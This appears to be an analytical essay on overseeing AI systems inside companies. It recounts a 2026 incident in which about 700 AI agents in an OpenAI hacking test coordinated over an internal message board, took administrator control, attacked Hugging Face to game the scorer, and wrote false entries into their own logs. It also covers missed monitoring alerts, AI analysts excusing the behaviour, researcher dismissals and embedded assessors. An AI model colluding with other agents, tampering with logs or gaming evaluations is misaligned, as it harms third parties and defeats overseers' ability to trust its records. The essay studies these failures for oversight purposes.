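The study then used 144 scenarios based on office and household tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock when the instructions left the guest list unclear. After training, the AI agent asked at 99.4% of the risky steps and 3.9% of the safe ones, and the overseer checked at 99.8% and 2.7%, respectively. Language models played both the human and the AI agent, so the experiment shows that two models can learn to coordinate, but not that a busy employee would. The models also learned by making unsafe choices and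 losing points for them, which a company can't allow when a single mistake could be catastrophic.

Overman and Bayati wanted to study an AI agent's reasons for deferring to a human, so they gave the human in their model no way to intervene when the agent acts alone. The model therefore describes trust without monitoring, and nothing in it prevents an agent that has a reason not to ask from acting alone.

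### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The test had 898 tasks. No model had ever solved 198 of them, and some of those were probably impossible. When AI agents could not solve their tasks honestly, they looked for ways to cheat. They were supposed to work alone, but many discovered they could exchange messages through a shared internal service, which Wijk and colleagues call a message board.

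Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They counted about 1,200 AI agents on the main message board between 8 and 13 July, which together sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model that ran without some of its usual safeguards in the test.

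OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find the answers to the tasks, while Wijk and colleagues think the AI agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it. The agents' written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected it to help the group. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours beforehand soon took part. At least one agent refused after concluding that the activity was malicious, according to a passage that a reader quoted in the comments on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*.

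OpenAI's staff had several earlier chances to notice what was happening.

| Date in 2026 | What staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | One team saw an AI agent using improvised messages and reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI's report mentions no wider response |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to a test in which AI agents were exchanging messages | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
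| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that AI agents had taken administrator control of the shared service | They took it offline and tightened access; testing resumed on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led to evidence linking OpenAI's AI agents to the break-in | OpenAI stopped the tests and informed Hugging Face |

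Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had both missed warnings and failed to act on them. Monitoring did produce an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, and the responders traced it to the right test, but on-call staff then advised that the test did not have to stop.

OpenAI hasn't explained that advice. Its report contains no sign that anyone concealed a problem in return for favours, so this doesn't look like collusion. The responders may have thought that strange behaviour was normal in a test of hacking ability, particularly if they believed the AI agents could not get out. They probably also had an incentive to let the test continue, since stopping it would have delayed colleagues' work, and a correct decision to stop would have prevented something nobody had yet seen.

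The people who could have used information about the messages also didn't receive it. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were unaware of the message board or its significance, although one OpenAI team had seen such messages in May. OpenAI adds that the behaviour of AI agents doesn't always fit existing categories of safety or security incident. A security specialist would look for a security flaw and fix it, as the responders did on 5 July. An alignment researcher might have been more worried that separate AI agents had started to organise. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company considered the incident as much a failure of alignment as of security.

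OpenAI now aims for its system to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. For the most severe alerts, the company expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under this rule, the responder in June would have needed a reason to let the test continue, rather than a reason to stop it. The rule also protects responders, who can tell an annoyed developer that they were following procedure.

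According to OpenAI, the monitoring it now uses would have alerted security staff more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company made the estimate after learning exactly what to look for. The June alert also came much earlier than the new monitoring's would have, so the rule about pausing may matter more than the faster detection.

### What the investigators left to AI

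At OpenAI's invitation, the three outside investigators spent six days at the company over three visits. OpenAI set the dates they would examine and agreed with them on seven questions, which did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or the quality of its own investigation. The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts of individual AI agents' actions and reasoning. Many were several million tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models process). A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which would take a person reading 250 words a minute about 50 hours. Reading 1,300 transcripts of that length would take more than 30 years of full-time work.

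The investigators therefore left most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was too much to check properly. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

The AI analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of whatever they were reading about. In one case, an AI agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and given it a harmless-sounding description. The first AI analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because the other AI agents on the message board had approved the change.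 A human overseer who thinks like the people she watches may also excuse their behavior, but she would be unlikely to accept their accomplices' approval as a justification.

GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, so the investigators were using one copy of the model to report on other copies. They found no case of it lying to them, but were not confident they would have noticed. According to Mother Jones, Greenblatt later wrote that the model's reports were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, and that good ways of overseeing many AI agents working together did not yet exist.

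The records were not entirely reliable either. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts contained false entries about what an AI agent had done, all of which were apparently small trials. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors see. These statements could both be true if the monitors use a different record from the one OpenAI gave the investigators, but neither report establishes whether they do. When an AI agent can alter its own log, an overseer has to confirm that the log is genuine before relying on it.

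The investigation still has value, because people checked many of the important passages themselves and the main findings rest on several kinds of evidence. They could not have covered the material at all without AI, but they had less confidence in their conclusions than they would have had about a smaller incident. In late July, just before the investigation began, METR called for fuller inquiries, which could take weeks or months, to trace such behaviour to its origins in training, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

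### Monitoring AI agents in everyday work

OpenAI was already monitoring its AI agents before the incident. In March 2026 it described a system for monitoring agents that write code inside the company. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) explained that one of OpenAI's own models, GPT-5.4 Thinking, read each session after it ended, including the agent's reasoning and tool use. The model looked for behaviour that conflicted with what the user wanted or with company rules, and passed suspicious cases to people.

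Help Net Security puts the coverage at about 99.9% of internal coding traffic, with reviews arriving around 30 minutes after a session. But OpenAI acknowledged after the incident that it had concentrated this monitoring on coding and not on research activities such as training and testing, where the message board appeared. The monitoring therefore gave little protection against problems in research. OpenAI later began monitoring all internal tool use, which covers both kinds of work.

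The delay matters more for some dangers than others. The AI agents on the main message board were active for more than two days before they attacked Hugging Face, so a warning after half an hour would have been early enough. But an AI agent can delete data or send a file outside the company in seconds. Help Net Security also points out that the review may come after a developer has accepted the code, in which case the company can only try to undo the damage.

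People remain the slowest part of the process. Suppose AI agents complete 100,000 sessions in a week and seriously misbehave in ten. A monitor that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless sessions will produce about 1,009 alerts, only nine of them real. At Anthropic, where a layered system sorts the cases first, people read about 30 summaries a week. If reviewers chose 30 of the 1,009 alerts at random, they would probably see none of the real ones. Whether they see the real ones therefore depends mostly on how well the AI monitor ranks its alerts, and they have little chance of noticing if it ranks them badly.

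Staff who keep seeing false alarms have good reasons to relax the rules. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers describe how a company might drop a monitoring rule that has never caught anything, add another exception to its access limits, or leave review requirements unchanged while the amount of code grows. Each choice saves time and looks sensible on its own, but all of them reduce safety.

In *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, a former OpenAI employee argues that a company should record and analyse all internal use of its best models, even if it trusts every employee completely. An honest developer can give an AI agent a reasonable instruction and have no idea what it does next. The essay compares AI companies to laboratories that handle dangerous germs, which must control air pressure however good their staff's intentions are. It recommends that companies at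 least keep logs, search them for signs of deception and follow up what they find.

The argument is strong because it separates whether a company trusts the developer from whether it trusts the AI agent, two questions that are easy to confuse. A company can trust the developer and still check the agent, much as a hospital that trusts its surgeons still counts the instruments after an operation. Developers may also accept monitoring more easily when the reason for it is the agent's behaviour rather than their own.

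In practice, monitoring an AI agent is hard to separate from monitoring the developer who uses it. A log of the agent's actions usually contains the developer's requests, including half-finished ideas and complaints about colleagues. If managers use these logs to judge developers' performance, developers will have reason to avoid the monitored tools or say less in them, and the safety team will learn less about both the agents and the developers. A company could reduce this risk by giving only the safety staff who investigate alerts access to the logs and by forbidding the use of logs in performance reviews.

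Someone must also have clear authority to act on an alert. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers found no person or team named in the companies' public documents as having the power to pause or restrict a model in internal use. They found one named role that could approve temporary use before an audit had finished, but none responsible for withdrawing that approval. Companies may have assigned these powers privately. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI promised to specify who can pause activity, isolate systems and approve a restart when an AI agent misbehaves. The on-call staff who investigated the alert on 27 June were looking at the right test, and under such a rule they would also have known whether they had the authority to stop it.

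## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was the company's main technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident. About five weeks after they published their findings, OpenAI dismissed him and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. All three say this was a pretext. The company was monitoring the people who helped oversee it, and the two sides disagree about which of them broke the other's trust.

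In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni describe their work at the company. Korbak helped write its safety strategy. Balesni, a founding member of the testing organisation Apollo Research, studied why models act against their makers' intentions. Wang co-led work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She also coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety research can keep up, and 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition calling for it.

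Before joining OpenAI, the three had worked on a paper about "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Overseers can read this reasoning to find out what a model is doing and why. The paper called this monitorability and warned that AI companies could easily lose it.

### The leak inquiry

During the summer of 2026, staff at several AI companies discussed new model designs ("architectures") that would let models reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid these designs. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, Balesni posted a link to the draft in an internal channel whose roughly two dozen members included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni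 and others had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that he gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt.

Greenblatt was also helping METR investigate the Hugging Face incident. Amelia Glaese, the executive responsible for research and safety, wanted to keep the investigators from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property, while Korbak argued internally that METR might get too little access. Korbak and Greenblatt messaged each other on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

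On 1 September the technology site The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused". Within weeks OpenAI opened a leak inquiry. Its security staff called in several employees, including Korbak, Balesni and Wang, and asked these three to unlock their personal phones. Some of their Signal chats with the suspected outside contact were set to delete messages automatically after a certain time. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected source of the leak. Greenblatt denies leaking anything.

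A week later OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) reported the departures on 1 October.

### Two accounts of the reasons

OpenAI and the researchers agree that the company was looking for a leak, that Korbak used Signal for work with an outsider, and that OpenAI had not approved the app. They disagree about whether any secret left the company, whether the rules were clear, and why the three lost their jobs. The researchers say OpenAI gave each of them a different reason.

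| | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He communicated with METR through unapproved channels | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still writing the rules for an unprecedented investigation |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking | He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything |
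| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it; she opened one sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes |

Korbak says that OpenAI put nothing in writing and gave no details of what he had said or when. All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company or being the source for The Information, and say its article damaged their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They had also heard a rumour about a shared board-level memo, but say nobody at OpenAI raised it with them.

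OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October in a statement reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). They wrote that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the inquiry had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers described, but did not say what it was. They denied that the decision had anything to do with raising concerns and said the company had never dismissed anyone for doing so.

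OpenAI's later statements added few details. The company told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. A spokeswoman told the *Journal* that the use of Signal was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said that the company did not object to Wang's access to the executive's email in itself. If so, OpenAI must object to something else Wang did, but it has not said publicly what.

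The disappearing messages make the dispute harder to settle. Korbak calls them a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, and they do protect secrets if somebody steals a phone, but they also delete evidence that could have cleared the researchers. A safety colleague who suspects a developer of skipping a test can check the logs, but OpenAI's investigators could not read messages Signal had already deleted. A company has good reason to want a record of what its staff tell outsiders about an investigation, and the researchers would now be better off with one too.

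### The letter and what followed

On 8 October the three researchers published a letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee and two advisory bodies. They recommended that OpenAI keep its public promise to place outside safety assessors inside the company, and not use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR. They also recommended that OpenAI keep its most advanced models monitorable, and that it protect open discussion between its safety researchers and outside experts, with clear rules on how employees may work with them.

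A research leader told staff in a memo that the company "strongly" agreed with the recommendations, but OpenAI's public statement was more guarded. Korbak and colleagues had asked OpenAI and its competitors not to go ahead with developments that further reduce monitorability. The company agreed that preserving it "requires an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI", which leaves open what OpenAI will do if its competitors refuse. It also said that many of its researchers already worked productively with safety organisations, but it set out no rules for contact with outsiders.

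Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote about the case at length, pointed out that OpenAI would have said it supported these recommendations whether or not it did, since no company announces that it opposes open discussion. He thought employees would be convinced only by something that demanded more of OpenAI than a statement, and he regarded clear and reasonable rules on outside contact as an early test.

OpenAI does not appear to have published such rules by December 2026. It did sign agreements in November with four outside assessors, including METR, so it has not used the dismissals to end that relationship. According to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the three former employees objected that the terms fell well short of what Sam Altman had promised in September.

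No lawsuit or whistleblower claim by any of the three researchers seems to have become public. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack, not the dismissals. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes him blaming an internal culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety. No court has tested that claim, and OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has found.

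### Were the reasons a pretext?

The podcast host Rob Wiblin thinks they probably were. He found the stated reasons weak and thought it suspicious that they differed even though all three meetings took place at the same time. But a single inquiry can find different faults in different people, and a company that expects an angry reaction may well hold the meetings at the same time so the first person can't warn the others.

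The inquiry could have led to these three even if nobody at OpenAI wanted to silence them, though it also looks suspicious that all were prominent advocates of safety. OpenAI was looking for someone who had leaked to a safety researcher outside the company, and the employees with the most contact with outside safety researchers were bound to be safety researchers themselves. If OpenAI had wanted to punish people for their opinions, it could have chosen from the hundreds who signed the pacing petition.

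When a company's rules are unclear, finding that an employee broke one is weak evidence of why the company dismissed them. Suppose that 80% of the employees who deal with outside experts have broken some information policy at least once, perhaps by using a convenient app. About half of all inquiries into three of these employees would find that all three had broken a policy. The company could truthfully say so, although most of their colleagues had broken one too. Judging OpenAI's motive requires knowing whether it treated others who did the same things in the same way, and only OpenAI has the records to show that. It questioned other employees too, but it hasn't said what it found on their phones.

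Balesni has considered both explanations. In October he wrote that OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. In a later post quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, he said that part of him wished it had been only a badly run investigation, mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep after a difficult summer. A badly run investigation is quite plausible. Investigators under pressure to find a leak could have taken deleted messages as a sign of guilt, and executives could have approved their findings without intending to weaken oversight.

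OpenAI may have good reasons for saying so little. Mowshowitz accepts that legal, ethical and practical difficulties can prevent a company from explaining a dismissal. Privacy is the weakest of these reasons, because Balesni has publicly invited OpenAI to write to the three researchers with any specific concerns. But a detailed explanation could reveal the secret the company was trying to protect, or who reported the researchers. The public evidence therefore doesn't settle whether OpenAI acted fairly, though it does show that the company removed three people from important safety work without giving outsiders any way to check its reasons.

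### The Aschenbrenner precedent

OpenAI had faced a similar dispute in April 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, who had both worked on the Superalignment team. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that the dismissals followed an internal investigation and that it was unclear what the two had allegedly leaked.

Aschenbrenner later gave his version, which Zvi discusses in *OpenAI #8*. He said he redacted a memo before sharing it with outside researchers, and that OpenAI also accused him of being unforthcoming. He believes he was really fired for taking concerns about the company's security to the board. Balesni likewise says he removed sensitive details before sharing a document with an outsider. In both cases the employee thought the document was safe to share, and OpenAI apparently concluded that it could not trust him to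 judge that.

Unlike Korbak, Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him explicitly what he had done wrong. Mowshowitz thinks the explanation made OpenAI look worse, because people could compare the offence with the punishment. A company may respond to such criticism by explaining less the next time, which protects it from criticism of its reasons but leaves employees unsure what they are allowed to do.

Other disputes have added to the suspicion. In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees, along with two from Google DeepMind, signed an open letter saying that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns about risks. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised them for giving few details. That August, Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on colleagues who wanted to publish research on the dangers of AGI. In February 2026,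 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed a plan to allow erotic content in ChatGPT. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* reported that the company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false".

A series of cases like this makes retaliation more plausible, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Most of the accounts come from people in conflict with the company, and safety staff who leave on bad terms attract more attention than salespeople who do. People who have heard of earlier cases are also more likely to believe the next one, whether or not it is true.

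### Warnings that went nowhere

On 29 September 2026, within days of the dismissals, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI had ignored warnings from its staff. According to DT Next's version, *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, two employees had emailed senior executives months before the Hugging Face attack because they worried that nobody was properly monitoring new models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to proceed as fast as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said no new security measures followed.

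The *Times* had seen the messages, so the claim doesn't rest only on what anonymous sources remembered. OpenAI replied that it took all such reports seriously and had internal channels for them. It had already conceded in August that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*. Still, executives at a large AI company probably receive many warnings, and newspapers report the ones that come before a disaster. To judge how carelessly OpenAI treated these two, one would need to know how many similar warnings it received and how many were unfounded.

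The two employees had volunteered a concern before anything went wrong, as trust-based oversight requires. That oversight failed because the executives had no duty to act on the concern and nobody independent of them received a copy. The public found out only because employees showed company messages to journalists without permission, which is the kind of disclosure that a leak inquiry exists to prevent. If a company ignores internal warnings and punishes external ones, its overseers have no effective way to raise an alarm.

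The same article reported weaknesses in OpenAI's computer security. In July, researchers from a company called Hacktron had found a way into OpenAI's systems that could have let them read everything on its Slack. Outsiders can therefore obtain secrets without any employee leaking them, though nothing suggests The Information got its story that way.

### What an overseer can safely say

OpenAI and the researchers it dismissed both appeal to trust, but they use the word in nearly opposite senses. OpenAI's research leaders wrote that they could not do their work "without a high degree of trust", meaning confidence that staff will keep information inside the company. The researchers wanted "high-trust" work with outside experts, in which people can share what they know without fear. A safety employee who works with outside assessors has to meet both expectations.

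Suppose the safety colleague in the Friday example finds half the tests missing, and an outside assessor asks her how testing went. She can answer if the rules let her describe any test result but not how the model works inside. But if she knows only that OpenAI dismissed somebody for talking to assessors in the wrong way, she will refer the assessor to her manager, who may want the release to go ahead.

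Unclear rules silence cautious employees far more than strict but clear rules need to. If a company ranks 20 kinds of information from least to most sensitive and clearly permits sharing the first ten, employees will share ten. If they instead think the limit is equally likely to be anywhere between five and 15, an employee who accepts only a 10% chance of crossing it will stop at six. A bolder colleague who thinks the matter is urgent and accepts a 70% chance will share 12. The company then learns less from its careful employees, while bolder ones still reveal its secrets.

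Fear of dismissal also adds to the temptations that Tirole described. In the earlier example, a safety employee could gain 5 in favours by keeping quiet about a skipped test and 10 by reporting it, so she reported it. If she now thinks there is a 1% chance that reporting it will lose her a job she values at 1,000, her expected gain from reporting falls by 10, to zero. Keeping quiet is then the better choice, even though the developer has offered her nothing more.

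It is uncertain whether this has happened at OpenAI. Korbak told the *Journal* that former colleagues were afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns, and Wang worries that employees will be too frightened to tell assessors what is really going on. Both are parties to the dispute. Mowshowitz noticed that current employees had not commented on the case, but they could be silent because they are afraid, because they think the dismissals were fair, or because their lawyers advised it. OpenAI could find out more by asking an outside body to survey its safety staff anonymously.

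Falk and Kosfeld's participants resented a limit less when it came from the rules than when somebody chose to impose it on them. OpenAI chose to search the phones of people it already suspected, so the searches may cause more resentment than a general rule would. Employees who expect the company to search their personal phones one day also have a reason not to message a lawyer, a journalist or a regulator, even when the law protects those messages.

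California's SB 53 offers fairly narrow protection. It covers safety employees who tell the Attorney General about a serious danger to the public, but METR is a private organisation, so talking to it is not the same as reporting to the state. A researcher who tells METR that a test was poor may do more for safety than a formal complaint would, with less legal protection.

### What a company may keep secret

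Nobody in the dispute argues that OpenAI should have no secrets. A stolen model could help criminals as well as competitors, and a description of an unfixed security flaw could help attackers. A company that could not trust its staff with such information would probably stop showing it to them, and safety researchers would be among the first to lose access. Glaese's caution about what METR could see was reasonable to that extent.

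Architecture is a harder case. It is among the most valuable things an AI company knows, and Anthropic also bars its staff from discussing it with METR, on the grounds that it is very likely to leak. Anthropic's employees at least know what they may not share. But Balesni and his colleagues were worried about architecture because they feared that a new design would make models' reasoning unreadable. A rule against discussing architecture at all would stop outsiders from hearing about one of the main dangers they are there to assess.

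An overseer can often describe the danger without describing the design. She might tell an assessor that a planned model writes down half as much of its reasoning as the last one, and that monitors catch fewer planted faults as a result, without explaining how the model works. This is roughly what Balesni says he did with his proposal. This approach still carries some risk, because a competitor who learns that OpenAI's staff urgently want to ban a certain design can guess that OpenAI is trying it. The company could reasonably ask to read such a description first, if it had to answer within a few days and could remove technical details but not the conclusion.

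Secrecy about missed tests, ignored warnings or who overruled whom is much harder to justify. These facts can embarrass a company and may expose it to lawsuits, but they rarely help anyone build or steal a model. OpenAI's critics say it withholds such information even from the state. The California complaint, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), accuses the company of answering subpoenas with public material and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office. If an official with legal powers has trouble getting such records, outsiders will depend even more on employees who are willing to talk.

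A company could also have someone independent review the evidence before it dismisses a safety employee over information. A board committee, or an outside lawyer appointed by the board, could read the messages in confidence, compare the case with how the company had treated others, and publish only whether the dismissal was justified. Employees would need a private way to speak to the reviewer. Transformer noted that in the 2024 inquiry into Altman's conduct, staff reportedly had no confidential way to give the investigators information. Neither OpenAI's statement of 9 October nor the researchers' letter mentions an independent review of the dismissals.

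## Outside assessors working inside the companies

In a post that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, Mikita Balesni recalled that in the week he left OpenAI, he saw outside auditors negotiating with the company for small improvements in what they could examine. He asked colleagues why anyone was still negotiating when Sam Altman had already promised outside assessors access like an employee's, and nobody had a good answer.

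Altman made the promise in September 2026, after a similar one by Dario Amodei. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Amodei made his in an essay of 12 September, in which he argued that AI companies must slow how fast they improve their models. Both men proposed what the companies now call embedded assessors or evaluators, who come from an outside organisation and work within the company to examine its safety practices. Later that month, executives of six AI companies made a weaker commitment in a voluntary document they signed at the White House. They agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported, but the auditor doesn't have to work inside the company.

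AI developers were already using outside testers. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described outside testing as a way to confirm safety claims or add evidence to them. But the testers mostly saw a model shortly before its release and very little of the company. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI gave it the finished model and the model's unedited reasoning. OpenAI's communications and legal staff then had to approve what METR wrote. A tester in that position can find faults in a model but can't tell whether someone at the company had already found them and been ignored.

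### Anthropic's agreements with Accenture and METR

Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published on 18 September, promised access "comparable to an employee's". The evaluators would watch models in training, follow release decisions, speak directly to employees and verify that Anthropic kept its safety commitments. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. Anthropic admitted that many details were unsettled and that no standards existed for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

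The agreement with METR, announced on 15 October, is more specific. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly question these redactions without revealing what they cover. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment.

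Reuters reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits to METR, while UA.News describes them as material that Anthropic may remove from METR's reports. The difference matters because an assessor can judge whether a removal hides a danger only if it has seen the removed material. Anthropic bans its staff from discussing architecture with METR, which suggests that Reuters is right, at least about that subject.

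Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators, and only METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier will receive more information than those in the lowest and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in this tier and is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

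Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. METR had also published its own proposal the day before the agreement, asking developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about limits on access. It is unclear whether publicity changed Anthropic's mind, but METR probably had a stronger position than a less well-known evaluator would have.

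### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that assessors would receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each assessment needs. These resources include source code, training data, monitoring systems and "checkpoints" (versions of a model saved at different points in its training). The four assignments differ considerably, judging by the terms Zvi quotes.

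| Assessor | Length | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Four months, with a team of six | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI approves which staff it may speak to and may redact confidential evidence |
| METR | One large training run | Misbehaviour during the run, including failures that OpenAI's own checks missed | Narrower than METR had proposed; a second assessment is not yet agreed |
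| Transluce | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Cannot publish results about models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire | No fixed length announced | What happens inside models as they train | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

Apollo has the clearest assignment. It will check four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Evidence could disprove any of these. Apollo will publish two reports and list the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

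METR can comment generally on practices and incidents at Anthropic, but at OpenAI it will study one training run. It can set its own priorities within that run. METR had wanted a broad survey of misaligned behaviour and an analysis of internal incidents, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive" than METR's proposal.

Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but pointed out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. If a developer skipped half the tests for a release, for example, an assessor would discover it only by accident. Transluce's second assessment would come closest to such a check, because OpenAI intends to show Transluce how test results inform release decisions.

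Critics also compared the programme with Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Tomek Korbak, another of the dismissed researchers, called the pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to withdraw quietly. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, objected that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessors' teams.

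OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors would have deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. That access can still fall short of an employee's. These assessors have to agree beforehand on where to look, while an employee can usually follow a question from one team to another.

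### A second audience for safety staff

Embedded assessors could help internal safety staff even if the assessors never test a model themselves. Suppose a safety employee finds that half the tests are missing, and an executive tells her to let the release go ahead. She could use an internal complaints channel, which the executive may influence, or go to a journalist and risk her job. With an assessor in the building, she could instead tell someone who already has permission to see the test results and whose career the executive doesn't control.

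The assessor's presence also makes silence riskier. In the previous example, fear of dismissal had reduced her expected gain from reporting to zero, while keeping quiet could gain her 5 in favours. Suppose there is now a 30% chance that an assessor discovers what she hid, and that she would then lose 20 in reputation. Her expected gain from keeping quiet falls to −1, so she reports the missing tests. The incentives of the developer and the executive change in a similar way, because securing her silence with favours no longer guarantees that the gap stays hidden.

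An assessor can also check whether staff concerns reach the board. He could choose 20 concerns that staff raised in the past year, find out who received each one, and ask the directors which ones they had heard about. An assessor doing this at OpenAI with access to email might have found the warnings that two employees sent to executives before the Hugging Face attack. Internal auditors could do the same check, but they would report to the board, while an assessor with publication rights could also tell the public if concerns had not reached the board.

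This could make some developers more guarded, as a direct line to the regulator might in Braithwaite's scheme. A developer who admits a mistake to his safety colleague may not mind if she repeats it to her manager, but he could object if it appears in a published report. Assessors could reduce this risk by reporting how often tests were missing without naming the developers responsible.

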